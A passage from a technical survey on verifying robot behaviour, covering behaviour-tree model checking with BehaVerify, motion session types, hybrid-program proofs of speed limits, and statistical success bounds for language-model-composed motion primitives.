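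| 519 | 0.24 | over 300 | 13.62 | over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | over 300 | 153.65 | over 300 |

Both encodings gave the same verdict wherever the direct one finished. The direct encoding has to store the current position in the tree and a status for every leaf. At 263 nodes, it has about 2²²⁷ possible states, compared with 2¹⁰ for fastforwarding, although the tree can reach only a tiny fraction of the 2²²⁷. LTL checking is still slow with fastforwarding, and for the largest trees in the series, the time more than triples each time the tree doubles in size.

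The benchmark also suits the method because its trees have only two variables, a counter and a Boolean, and with fastforwarding the number of states depends on the variables and their ranges. Ingrand's drone tree has far fewer nodes but more variables, and BehaVerify took 87 seconds to check one property of it.

On the same series, MoVe4BT, a separate verification tool for behaviour trees, was slower than fastforwarding and about as slow as the direct encoding, and it stopped with an error at 2,055 nodes. These times exclude loading for MoVe4BT and translation for BehaVerify, which took at most about three seconds. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024) had already reported an advantage of roughly two orders of magnitude over MoVe4BT, but that comparison couldn't separate the effect of the encoding from other differences between the tools. MoVe4BT has features that BehaVerify lacks,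 including nodes that truly run in parallel and durations for individual nodes.

### The low battery that hides a critical one

Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt Ingrand's drone tree as drone3, matching it as closely as BehaVerify allows, with the drone's position on a grid of whole numbers. BehaVerify proved the drone's height limit in 87 seconds, while BT2Fiacre didn't finish within five minutes on the same computer. Ingrand needed about 80 minutes to build the states and check the height on his own, larger machine. That is about 55 times as long, though the two models aren't identical. The drone3 results therefore don't support the description of BehaVerify by Serbinowska and colleagues as several orders of magnitude faster. BehaVerify needed only 0.48 seconds for a rewritten tree that stores its progress in variables instead of in nodes with memory.

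Because checks were now cheap, they tried more properties. One of them requires that whenever the main part of the mission is active and the battery is critical, the first `land` leaf is active as well:

G (main_active ∧ battery = critical ⇒ land_active).

nuXmv returned a counterexample, which anyone can follow in the listing of the tree above:

1. The measurement finds the battery low. The drone sets off for the charging station, and `goto_waypoint` returns running.
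2. The battery becomes critical during the flight.
3. On the next tick, the reactive sequence starts again from its first child, as it should. But this child is the battery sequence, which has memory, so it goes straight back to the flight. It skips the measurement and both tests for a critical battery.
4. The drone keeps flying and doesn't land.

The tree won't measure the battery again until `goto_waypoint` succeeds or fails. Although the sequence at the top is reactive, the memory one level down prevents a new battery check on every tick.

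Serbinowska and colleagues conclude that the flaw is in the tree, and Ingrand's own Fiacre code for a sequence with the same three children supports them, because it sets the counter to 3 after the third child returns running. His original tree would therefore skip the measurement too, so the rebuilding didn't introduce the fault. HIPPO executes the same logic, so the real drone would have the problem as well. Ingrand injected random battery faults while the drone was flying its mission, and the drone landed as expected. But such a test finds the fault only if the battery drops to low and then becomes critical on the way to the charger.

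His proof missed the fault because the timed landing property applies only after a measurement finishes with a critical result, so it doesn't constrain a flight with no measurements. The property holds for the faulty tree and would also hold for a corrected one. Serbinowska and colleagues give this explanation and add that Fiacre should in principle be able to find the fault too.

TINA probably couldn't find the fault in the model that Ingrand published, even with the right property and unlimited time, because only `measure_battery` can change the battery level there. Once the drone sets off with a low battery, the level stays low until the flight ends, so the dangerous state can't occur. In drone3, the battery turns critical while the tree is skipping the measurement. To find the fault, TINA would need a model in which the level can change without a measurement. Fiacre can express such outside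 changes, and Proskill uses them, but Ingrand left adding them to BT2Fiacre for future work.

Making the battery sequence reactive would fix the tree, because the drone would then measure its battery on every tick of the flight. A monitor outside the tree would also help, since it doesn't depend on which node the tree resumes.

### Neural networks as leaves

BehaVerify can also check trees in which a leaf uses a neural network. Serbinowska and colleagues tested this with the wandering drone on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles, using a network instead of a conventional path-planning algorithm to choose the next move. The network takes the positions of the drone and the goal as four whole numbers and outputs one of the four directions or no move. They trained two such networks, each with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. One gave the correct move for all of its training data, and the other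 for 99.95 per cent.

Four inputs with ten values each have 10⁴ combinations. BehaVerify runs the network on all of them and writes the 10,000 answers into the model as a table. nuXmv never sees the neurons, and its verdict is exact for that particular network. The first property was that the drone never enters an obstacle, and it held for both networks. The second was that the drone always eventually reaches its goal, unless the goal lies inside an obstacle:

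AG (AF (drone = goal) ∨ goal ∈ obstacles).

Only the network with the perfect score satisfied it. In the other network's counterexample, the network repeatedly chose an action that made no progress, so the drone stopped and never arrived. An error in one case out of 2,000 was enough to cause this, because a stationary drone gives the network the same inputs on the next tick and gets the same output. Checking the network alone could easily miss this, since a single decision to stay put is harmless.

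Checking the property took 9 seconds for the perfect network and 33 seconds for the other. The amount of computation hardly depends on the size of the network, because a larger network only makes the table slower to fill in, and nuXmv's work depends on the number of rows. But the number of rows grows quickly with the size of the grid, and a grid of 100 by 100 cells would need 100 million. A leaf that takes a camera image as its input, such as a large learned policy, would need a table too large to build.

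BehaVerify has other modes for such inputs that write out the network's layers as formulas. In these modes, each additional neuron adds to what the solver must process, but Serbinowska and colleagues report no measurements for them.

### A world that stands still during a tick

BehaVerify's semantics assume that every leaf returns immediately and that the environment changes only between ticks. A leaf that starts a long calculation must therefore return "running" and collect the result on a later tick. These assumptions make it possible to treat a whole tick as a single transition.

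On a real robot, a tick takes time. Suppose the tea robot's tree tests whether the hallway is empty and then sends the robot in during the same tick. If the tick lasts a tenth of a second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres between the test and the robot's first movement, which a small safety margin covers. If the test waits two seconds for an image classifier, the person moves three metres. The proof that the robot never carries hot tea past anyone would still hold in the model, because nobody in the model moves during a tick. BT2Fiacre can let time pass at each node, but this doesn't help as long as only the tree's leaves can change the modelled state of the world.

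The user of BehaVerify also decides which variables belong to the environment and which to the blackboard, the tree's shared memory. Only the tree's leaves can change a blackboard variable. If the user had put the drone's battery level on the blackboard and let only the measuring leaf change it, drone3 would have passed the battery check.

The variables also need bounds. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* shows that a tree with bounded variables is equivalent to a finite-state machine, while one with unbounded variables can be as powerful as a Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide every property of such trees. BehaVerify accepts unbounded whole and real numbers, but nuXmv then has to use different methods, which don't support CTL. Serbinowska and colleagues report results only for bounded variables.

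Because the model's variables are bounded, it represents the drone's position as a cell on a grid. The proof that the drone never enters an obstacle therefore applies to a point that jumps from one cell to the next and whose exact position is always known. The model leaves out the width of the rotors, the path between cells and gusts of wind.

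## Types and proofs that include motion and geometry

BehaVerify models the drone as a point on a grid, but a real robot's body takes up space throughout a movement, and ordinary types and preconditions don't describe that space. Suppose two robot arms stand on either side of the kitchen shelf, and a plan calls `pick(blue_cup)` on one and `pick(white_cup)` on the other at the same time. Both calls are well typed and both preconditions hold, but the arms can still hit each other because neither skill's contract covers where the arm will be during the movement.

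Session types describe the order in which programs may send and receive messages. *Motion Session Types for Robotic Interactions* (Majumdar, Pirron and colleagues, 2019) added timed motions to these types. *Multiparty Motion Coordination* (Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey, 2020) also builds on session types, extending types to the movements of several robots that exchange messages.

### A handover between a cart and an arm

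In the main example of the 2020 paper, a cart shuttles between a red arm and a green arm. In each round, it chooses one arm, which takes an object from it while the other arm carries on with its own work. A global type describes the messages and motions of all the robots together. In simplified form, the branch for the green arm looks like this:

```
cart -> green : arrive(start, target, travel time)
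cart -> red   : free
(
  cart moves to green  |  green works
  cart -> green : ready
  cart idles           |  green picks
  green -> cart : ok
  cart moves back      |  green works
)
*
( red works )
repeat
```

A vertical bar joins two motions that run for the same length of time. A star separates two groups of robots that can proceed independently. Messages take no time in the model.

The checker projects the global type onto each robot by keeping only the steps in which that robot takes part. The green arm's projection is to receive `arrive`, work, receive `ready`, pick, send `ok` and work again. The checker compares each robot's program with that robot's projection. A program for the green arm that sent `ok` before picking would fail this check. On the real robots, it could make the cart drive away while the arm was still reaching for the object.

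Separate agreements between pairs of robots would not be enough to prevent deadlock. In an example from 2019, a cart sends `fold` to the lower half of an arm, the lower half passes the command to the upper half, and the upper half replies `ok` to the cart. A cart program that waits for `ok` before sending `fold` would satisfy each pairwise agreement, but all three programs would wait for ever. The cart's projection from the global type rules this out by fixing the order of the two messages.

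Robots can also get stuck because one in the middle of a movement may be unable to respond to a message. The type therefore marks each motion as interruptible or not. Working and idling are interruptible, while driving and picking are not. Within a group, at most one robot at a time may run a non-interruptible motion, and that robot must send the next message. This is why the cart sends `ready` after driving and the arm sends `ok` after picking. Every robot in the group must also send or receive a message between motions, since that message signals when to switch.

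The checker can test these ordering rules quickly, without geometry, but the rules exclude some useful manoeuvres, such as two arms carrying a heavy tray together when neither can safely stop.

### Duration, occupied space and the solver

Each motion has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition, like the skills in ONERA's language. The contract also includes an assumption about what the other robots do during the motion, a guarantee about the robot's own movement at every instant, a duration, and a footprint. The footprint is the region of space that the robot may occupy, and it can change over time.

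The cart accelerates at a constant rate a until it is halfway to its target, then slows down at the same rate. Covering a distance d this way takes

t = 2√(d/a).

With an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², for example, a two-metre trip takes four seconds. The cart's footprint is a box that moves with it. For the arm, Majumdar and colleagues replace the complicated shape with a half-sphere around its base. The cart has to enter this half-sphere, so the arm's footprint shrinks as the cart approaches. Otherwise the two footprints would overlap. Apart from its base, the arm must stay above a level that rises to the height of the cart. The `arrive` message contains the cart's start, its target and a lower bound on its travel time, which determine how quickly the arm must clear the way.

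For each pair of joint motions, the checker asks dReal, an SMT solver that can handle curves and angles, to prove that the footprints stay apart:

G₁ ∧ G₂ ⇒ FP₁ ∩ FP₂ = ∅.

G₁ and G₂ are the two robots' guarantees, and FP₁ and FP₂ are their footprints at the same instant. The solver must also show that each robot's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption, that the durations are compatible, and that each robot stays inside its own footprint.

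That last obligation is easy to get wrong. In the example, the front of the cart's footprint advances at a steady speed and reaches the target after the announced travel time. Suppose the programmer announces the true time, four seconds. The cart starts slowly but is ahead of the steady pace in the second half, so after three seconds it has covered 1.75 metres, while the front of its footprint has advanced only 1.5. The check would fail because the cart is 25 centimetres outside the space it must stay in. Announcing 3.4 seconds would make the footprint move fast enough.

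Majumdar and colleagues prove that if all the checks succeed and the robots start apart, the modelled system never gets stuck or has a collision. dReal works to a numerical tolerance, so it may fail to prove that two robots miss each other if they pass extremely close. Majumdar and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, since most programs should leave a clear gap.

### Splitting the specification

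In the 2019 system, every motion had a fixed duration, and all the robots had to start and finish each motion together. The red arm would have had to synchronise with the others every time the cart and the green arm changed motion. A long movement also had to be cut into pieces as short as the shortest motion running at the same time.

The star in the global type, called the separating conjunction, removes this requirement. The two sides must share no robots and exchange no messages, and no motion on one side may depend on the physical state of the other. The programmer must also supply two regions of space that never overlap, each containing all the motions on one side. The checker can then examine each side separately. In the example, the red arm needs no further messages until the round ends.

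Majumdar and colleagues tested the effect on carts driving back and forth in parallel lanes. With the separating conjunction, verification time grew in proportion to the number of carts, while the older system soon reached the 200-second limit. They also ran both systems on four tasks, three with two carts and an arm and one, "fetch", with one cart and an arm. The table gives the seconds spent checking that the motions are compatible. This check takes up almost all of the verification time.

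| Task | 2019 system | 2020 system |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch: an arm on a cart drives to an object and takes it | over 3,600 | 7 |
| Handover: the arm takes an object from a second cart | 2,224 | 70 |
| Twist and turn: the arm and both carts move at once | 599 | 203 |
| Underpass: a cart drives under an obstacle | 187 | 114 |

The improvement ranges from a factor of 1.6 for "underpass" to about 32 for "handover". The result for "fetch" looks even better, but it depends on two of the older system's 217 solver queries that didn't finish within an hour, and Majumdar and colleagues suspect a bug in the solver. The other 215 took 134 seconds. The new specifications are longer, with the global type for "underpass" growing from 21 lines to 65.

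In 2019, Majumdar and colleagues reported verification times of only 38 seconds for "handover" and 56 for "underpass". While building the new system, they found bugs in the old verifier that had left its collision checks incomplete. Verifying "handover" took almost 60 times as long after they fixed the bugs, although they also adapted the programs slightly for the comparison. The theory behind the original results was sound, but the incomplete checks meant the results didn't fully establish that the robots would avoid each other. The newer verifier is about 4,000 lines of Python plus dReal, and any proof it produces depends on that code being correct.

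### Three robots sorting objects

For a harder test, Majumdar and colleagues wrote a sorting task in which a cart collects an object from a producer, takes it to a colour sensor, and delivers it to one of two arms. They verified the task and ran it with a cart, a custom arm and a commercial Panda arm. The producer and the sensor ran their programs, but people did the physical work for both.

Checking the motions took 2,410 seconds, or about 40 minutes, while all the other checks together took just over three seconds. The robots' programs have 131 lines and the global type has 96, but the descriptions of the robots and their motions have 1,163. Much of this description can be reused because it is specific to the robots rather than to the sorting task. Someone also had to write the annotations that divide the space.

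The cart had no position sensor and estimated its position by counting motor steps. The error in this estimate grew as the cart drove, so the experimenters moved it back to the correct position by hand after each round. The collision proof assumes that the cart is where its program calculates it to be, which would eventually have become false without this correction. A cart that measured its position could avoid the problem, but the proof would then need a bound on the measurement error.

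Later research on global types includes *Design-by-Contract for Flexible Multiparty Session Protocols* (Gheri, Lanese and colleagues, 2022), which lets a participant act in only some of a protocol's scenarios. It covers messages between programs and does not include motion. *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* (2024) and *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (2025) cite motion session types, but they too are about communication protocols.

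### Proving a speed limit

*Skill-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Knüppel, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines the controller of a single vehicle in more detail. In its example, an unmanned vehicle follows another vehicle along the hard shoulder of a road. It must stay at least 10 metres behind the leading vehicle and drive no faster than 2.7 m/s. Its acceleration may not exceed 4 m/s², and its brakes must be able to provide at least 5 m/s² of deceleration.

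They represent the vehicle as a skill graph, which links each skill to the skills it depends on. For example, keeping the distance depends on selecting the vehicle to follow and on controlling speed, and controlling speed depends on accelerating, braking and estimating the vehicle's motion. They count even the radar and the brake system as skills, although a planner would never call them directly.

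Each skill has a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations for the physical movement. The program for controlling speed works roughly like this:

```
repeat
  if vmax - v <= T*A: choose any a from -B to 0
  if vmax - v >= T*A: choose any a from -B to A
  follow x' = v, v' = a for at most T seconds, with v >= 0
```

Here x is the position, v the speed and a the acceleration. A and B are the limits on acceleration and braking, and T is the longest time between two decisions. The equations state that position changes at the rate v and speed at the rate a. The proof obligation for a skill is

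assumption → [program] guarantee,

which means that every run starting in a state where the assumption holds ends in a state where the guarantee holds. A run may stop at any instant while the vehicle is moving, so the proof also covers the time between decisions. A model that only has states at the ends of ticks cannot do this.

The speed limit holds because the vehicle's speed can increase by at most T·A before its next decision. If it decides ten times a second, T·A is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 m/s, so it may accelerate only at speeds up to 2.3 m/s. The program allows any acceleration within the stated ranges, so the proof covers every controller that stays within them.

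### Combining proofs about skills

A skill's assumption consists of the guarantees of all the skills below it, except where a skill in between has a new guarantee about the same variable. The distance-keeping skill's assumption therefore includes the braking limit, even though the speed-control skill lies in between.

A rough calculation shows why keeping the distance needs both limits. From 2.7 m/s, a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² needs 2.7² / (2 × 5) = 0.73 metres to stop. If it makes decisions ten times a second, it may travel another 0.27 metres before the next one. If the leading vehicle stopped instantly, the follower would need a gap of about 11 metres to stay 10 metres away. With brakes half as strong, it would need almost 12 metres, so a controller designed for the stronger brakes could violate its guarantee.

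Knüppel and colleagues built one skill graph for keeping distance and another for staying in the lane. Both contain the skill for controlling speed. They prove that two valid graphs can be combined without re-proving any skill, as long as the assumptions in the combined graph don't contradict each other. This condition is necessary because any guarantee can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

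The proofs for the distance graph took 8,515 steps in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs, and those for the lane graph took 27,916. Proving the combined graph from scratch would take another 32,662, for a total of 69,093. Reusing proofs reduces the total to 32,662, or by 52.7 per cent. This reduction comes entirely from not repeating identical proofs, since the larger total counts the proof for controlling speed three times. Knüppel and colleagues don't report how many steps a single proof about the whole vehicle takes, so the figure doesn't show how much effort splitting the vehicle into skills saves. There is other evidence that splitting helps, since KeYmaera X proved three of the four main skills automatically but needed human guidance for the model of the whole vehicle.

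Knüppel and colleagues also state a theorem for combining the separate proofs into one about a single program for the whole vehicle. As printed, the theorem fails when a skill depends on more than one other skill. The assembled program runs only one of these lower skills, chosen arbitrarily, before running the higher skill. But the higher skill's proof assumes the guarantees of all the lower ones. Suppose one lower skill sets x to 1, another sets y to 1, and the higher skill adds x and y and guarantees a result of 2. Each skill has a correct proof, but the assembled program may set only x, and if y was 7, the result would be 8. Running all the lower skills first would fix this example, but in general it would also have to be proved that none of them undoes another's guarantee. The vehicle example depends less on the theorem, because the researchers also verified its combined model directly.

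### When the real robot differs from its motion model

Both approaches can prove claims about distances, speeds and bodies that ONERA's resources cannot express, but they need an accurate description of the physical robot. Majumdar and colleagues can include a disturbance, such as a push on the cart, by treating the environment as another participant that is guaranteed to keep the push within a stated bound. The proof then holds for every push within that bound, but only measurements or engineering knowledge can justify the bound itself.

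Some details are easy to leave out of a proof. In their 2019 experiments, Majumdar and colleagues excluded the gripper from the arm's footprint and did not model the objects it held, because their check would have treated gripping as a collision. The proof therefore couldn't rule out the arm knocking a held object against something. In the vehicle example, the speed estimate may be off by 0.03 m/s, but the speed control program uses the exact speed. A vehicle that underestimated its speed by that much could reach 2.73 m/s without its controller breaking any rule.

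Perception is a larger gap. Majumdar and colleagues leave out cameras, localisation and mapping. Knüppel and colleagues include perception skills in the graph and give them requirements, for example that object recognition must track vehicles at relative speeds of up to 60 m/s. Their proofs about the vehicle's movement assume that these requirements are met. They mention deep learning as one way to detect obstacles. If a learned detector missed the leading vehicle, the assumption behind the distance proof would be false.

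In the speed example, a neural network could choose the acceleration, and the proof would still apply if a simple program clipped each choice to the permitted range and the motors and brakes delivered the acceleration that the program requested. For a learned arm movement, someone would have to show that the whole arm stays inside its declared footprint at every instant, from every permitted starting position. A thousand successful test runs could support a claim about how often the arm stays inside, but they would not prove that it always does.

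## Statistical guarantees for composed behaviours: the scooping robot

A run of successful tests can support a numerical claim about a robot even without a model of its motors, its camera or the sand it scoops. In *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023) derive such a claim for behaviours that a language model assembles from a fixed library. They tested the method on a simulated explorer and on a robot arm that scoops sand from one container into another.

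### A graph of primitives with a check after each one

The library contains motion primitives, each written as a tuple

P = (Ξ, A, U, R).

Ξ is the set of parameters the primitive can take. A gives the parameters valid for the robot's current state x and the environment d, so it acts as a precondition. U is the controller that moves the robot. R gives the states in which the robot should end up, so it acts as a postcondition.

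A behaviour is a directed graph of these primitives. Each edge leads to the next primitive and includes a method for choosing that primitive's parameter. The language model receives written descriptions of the primitives, along with some helper functions, and returns a graph.

The simulated robot is a point on a 10 by 10 grid with 30 obstacles and three goals. One primitive drives it to a cell, and the other reads the labels of the cells around it. The user first asked a component built on ChatGPT for a behaviour that explores until it finds a goal. The request itself specified the search rule, which was to go to the explored cell with the most unexplored neighbours, read the labels there, and repeat. The second behaviour reuses the first and then moves the robot between the goal and the starting cell five times.

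After a run, the checker goes through a log of the primitives, their parameters ξ and the states x_f in which they ended. For each entry it evaluates a certificate:

x_f ∈ R(ξ, d).

The driving primitive's certificate holds if the robot is in the cell it was sent to. A run succeeds if the behaviour finishes and every certificate holds. If the language model produces a graph that crashes, the run counts as a failure. But a graph that moved back and forth four times when the user asked for five would pass, because the certificates only describe the primitives.

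### From successful runs to a bound

For each test, Benton and colleagues draw a robot state and an environment uniformly at random from all the pairs in which the behaviour can start. In the exploration task, at least one goal must be reachable. Let p be the behaviour's true probability of success over such draws. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is pᴺ. If p is below 1 − ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, so a behaviour that falls short of the claim will rarely pass every test. After N successes, the confidence in the claim "p is at least 1 − ε" is therefore

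1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The explorer succeeded in all of its first 100 runs. With ε = 0.05, this gives a confidence of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, meaning that a behaviour with a success rate below 95 per cent would succeed in all 100 runs less than 0.6 per cent of the time. The probability that this particular behaviour has a success rate of at least 95 per cent would also depend on how reliable such behaviours usually are.

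Benton and colleagues then ran the behaviour in 2,000 more environments sampled from the same simulated grid, and it succeeded every time. They offer this as a check on the 95 per cent claim, but the same formula supports a much stronger one. With 99 per cent confidence, the success rate is at least 99.77 per cent, though this still applies only to the simulator.

The formula doesn't contain the size of the graph or the complexity of the controllers. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, whose approach the 2023 work adapts, also give a minimum number of samples that is independent of the system's complexity. A large neural network needs no more test runs than a ten-line controller. The number depends on the success rate claimed and the confidence C required:

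N ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ε).

| Claimed success rate | Runs without failure for 95% confidence | Runs without failure for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A claim of 99.9 per cent at 99 per cent confidence thus requires about 4,600 runs without a failure. At one minute per run, the robot would have to work for 77 hours without a break. Small tests establish much less than they seem to. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

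If any run fails, the tester needs the full binomial formula instead. One failure in 100 planned runs lowers the confidence in a 95 per cent success rate from 99.4 to 96.3 per cent. The tester can't repair the program and then leave out the failed run, because the repaired program is a new behaviour and its count restarts at zero.

### Fifty-nine scoops

The physical robot was a UR5e, a six-jointed arm with a depth camera on its wrist. A programmer had already written the scooping motion, but both containers first had to be in the camera's view. The language model helped the user choose a suitable viewing position by translating instructions into small movements and rotations of the arm. In the resulting behaviour, the arm moves to this position, scoops, returns and repeats.

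Nobody could specify in advance which viewing positions would work for every container placement, so the tests had to establish this. Before each scoop, a computer chose a random distance from a fixed point and the experimenters placed the containers by hand. All 59 trials succeeded. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, this is just enough to claim a success rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

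The hardware experiment had only one primitive, so the evidence about graphs with several primitives comes from the simulated grid. The certificate for scooping is also weak. Benton and colleagues define R as a small region around the viewing position, so an arm that returned there after spilling all the sand would satisfy it. They recorded whether the robot could perform its scooping motion in each trial, but do not report how much sand it moved.

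The bound also requires independent trials. Benton and colleagues assume that the errors in placing the containers by hand are independent. However, they count the level and distribution of the sand as part of the environment, and each scoop changes both unless someone refills and levels the container. *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. Fifty-nine trials run on one afternoon, with the same lighting and camera calibration, may therefore provide less information than 59 independent trials.

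### Testing skills separately

Every new graph needs its own set of runs. It would be cheaper to test each skill once and calculate the success rate of any plan that uses it. Suppose a plan has ten skills, each with a 95 per cent chance of success. If their failures are independent, the plan succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the skills' failures are not independent, the worst case is that no two skills fail in the same run. The plan then fails in 10 × 5 = 50 per cent of runs. In the best case, all ten skills fail in the same 5 per cent of kitchens, and the plan succeeds in the other 95 per cent.

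These totals are low because the example assumes that each skill really does fail one time in twenty. If ten skills have each passed all 59 of their tests, those results are better evidence for the plan than ten separate claims of 95 per cent. If the skills are independent and the whole plan succeeds with probability p, the probability that all 590 tests succeed is p⁵⁹. That is also the probability that 59 runs of the whole plan all succeed, so the tester could claim 95 per cent for the plan too.

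The calculation is sound only if each skill starts from the same range of states in the plan as in its own tests. Otherwise, even the worst-case figure of 50 per cent does not hold. For example, a `pick` skill tested only with the robot perfectly parked might succeed 95 per cent of the time in tests, but never after a `goto` that always parks too far away.

### A plan's probability of success

Konidaris and colleagues work out what a planner needs to know instead. They replace the set of possible end states in the inclusion test with a probability distribution. Let Z₀ be the distribution of starting states and Zⱼ₋₁ the distribution after the first j − 1 skills have run successfully. The probability that the robot can execute all n skills is

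∏ⱼ ∫ P(s ∈ Iⱼ) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds,

where Iⱼ is the start set of skill j and the product runs from j = 1 to n. P(s ∈ Iⱼ) is a probabilistic precondition, the estimated probability that the skill can start in state s. It is a probability because the robot learns the start set from examples and is unsure about states it hasn't tried. To include the goal, they add a final skill that does nothing and can start only in a goal state.

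The tea robot's `goto` stops within 30 cm of a mark, but `pick` needs the robot within 10 cm. How often `pick` can start therefore depends on where `goto` stops. If the stopping points are spread evenly over the larger circle, `pick` can start in about 11 per cent of cases. If better navigation puts 90 per cent of them inside the smaller circle, `pick` can start that often without being changed.

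A planner can multiply fixed probabilities, one for each pair of successive skills, if a skill's starting state doesn't affect its distribution of end states, or affects it only in ways that never change the chance of running a later skill. Otherwise, Konidaris and colleagues split the skill into variants. Their program used 4,000 recorded skill executions in a computer game to split nine skills into 39 variants. A single success rate for "jump left" would be wrong in both of two places, because jumping left from beside a certain block puts the character on top of it, but jumping left from the top reaches the next ledge only 53 per cent of the time.

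### What happens when learned skills are chained

Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, measured how far a chain's success rate can fall below the product of its skills' individual rates. In their simulated kitchen tasks, a robot arm opened drawers and moved bowls and bottles. The learned skills succeeded 79 per cent of the time on average when run on their own, and multiplying gives an expected success rate of roughly 49 per cent for a chain of three. When the skills were chained, 88.5 per cent of runs completed the first skill, 34.3 per cent the first two and 7.6 per cent all three. These results come from the ten chains with the lowest success rates, so the size of the drop isn't typical.

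To find the cause, they returned parts of the scene to their usual state when a skill stalled. Without any reset, the chains succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time. Resetting only the arm raised this slightly, to 13.2 per cent. Resetting the whole scene, including drawers and objects that earlier skills had moved, raised it to 51.8 per cent, close to the rate predicted by multiplying the skills' individual success rates. The comparison is rough, since the reset also gave a stalled skill another attempt.

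The declared contracts don't reveal this problem. In *BOSS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that puts a potato in a bowl and then moves the bowl to a cabinet. The contract for moving the bowl has no condition about potatoes, so its precondition still holds. But the policy was trained on images of an empty bowl and may fail when the bowl contains a potato. They made one such irrelevant change to each of 44 tasks and tested four learned models. Depending on the model, performance fell on 50 to 68 per cent of the tasks, and the average relative drop on those tasks was between 34 and 67 per cent. Training on 57,000 demonstrations with more varied scenes, instead of 2,000, improved only one of the four models.

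Other experiments show the same loss. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports that skills do worse in sequence than when each starts from a state like those in its training data. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of typed household skills in simulation. Most skills succeeded in 77 to 100 per cent of trials when started from states saved from demonstrations, although some had fewer than ten trials. When an agent combined the skills into ten longer tasks, the robot completed an average of 19.5 per cent of the steps and almost never finished a whole task. For example, a navigation skill could bring a can into view and meet a loosely written postcondition, but leave the can out of the arm's reach.

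Training each skill on its predecessor's end states, as Nouri and colleagues did with their simulated arm, can reduce the loss. On their own, reaching, grasping and lifting succeeded 97.8, 94.0 and 98.7 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of about 91 per cent for the chain, which succeeded in 86 per cent of 450 simulated runs. Each skill's success rate was less than three percentage points lower in the chain than on its own.

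### Separate tests that do combine

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) place stricter requirements on each skill so that results for separate skills can be combined. From every state in its entry set, a skill must reach its exit set within a time limit with probability at least p. Each exit set must also lie either completely inside or completely outside any other skill's entry set. They prove that a simple model with one success probability per skill then gives a lower bound on the whole system's probability of success. For ten skills in sequence, each with a success probability of at least 95 per cent, multiplication would give a guaranteed lower bound of about 60 per cent, without a separate assumption of independence.

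The condition is demanding because it must hold from every state in the entry set, whereas random tests measure an average over starting states. A skill that always fails in one corner covering 5 per cent of its entry set, and succeeds everywhere else, has an average success rate of 95 per cent. But if the previous skill always ends in that corner, the two skills in sequence always fail. Neary and colleagues estimate success probabilities from sampled runs, which can miss such a corner, though this is less of a risk when the entry set is small. The benefit of their approach is that skills can be reused. In one experiment, their algorithm correctly predicted that previously trained skills would meet the requirement in a new environment, without running them there.

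### Different conditions, rare accidents and new graphs

The guarantee for the scooping robot applies only to container placements drawn from the same distribution as in the tests. The tests sampled placements uniformly, but few workplaces use every part of a table equally often. Suppose the 5 per cent of placements that might fail are all at the far edge of the table, and a factory puts its containers there ten times as often as the experimenters did. The robot could then fail in half of its runs without contradicting the test result.

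The bound also counts every failure equally. A tea robot that makes ten deliveries a day with a success rate of 99.9 per cent will fail three or four times a year. Those failures are acceptable if the robot returns to its dock with the tea, but not if it scalds someone. At ten deliveries a day, the 4,603 test runs needed to support the 99.9 per cent claim would take about fifteen months.

The certificates could miss such an accident because they depend only on the state in which each primitive ends. If the robot bumped into someone on the way and still reached its destination, the run would count as a success. The underlying theorem allows a stricter score based on the whole movement, such as one derived from a temporal-logic formula. A tester could then fail any run in which the robot carried hot tea past a bystander.

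Changing the graph also requires new tests, because later skills may then start from different states. SkiNet's safety results have the advantage of covering every plan. Sampling covers only the tested behaviour, but it includes effects that no model describes.

Language models make new graphs easy to produce, which creates a further statistical problem. Suppose a model generates twenty graphs, each of which fails in 5 per cent of runs. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 59 tests without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. A developer who keeps generating graphs until one passes can't claim 95 per cent confidence in that graph. One remedy is to test the chosen graph again on fresh samples and count only those runs.

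## Plans written by language models: what a type check establishes

Testing a new plan statistically takes dozens of robot runs, but a program can check the types of the plan's calls almost instantly. So a type check is a natural first step when a language model writes a new plan for every command. The check works only if the model writes calls to fixed skills, because unrestricted code can contain new functions and motor commands that have no contracts.

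Free code also fails for more ordinary reasons, such as having the wrong structure. In *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025) used five models to compare their own restricted language with ProgPrompt, an earlier system in which a language model writes the robot's program in Python. With ProgPrompt, the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, produced the fewest programs that ran without editing. Their programs usually expressed the right task, but often in an unexpected form, such as a class where the robot's software needed a function.

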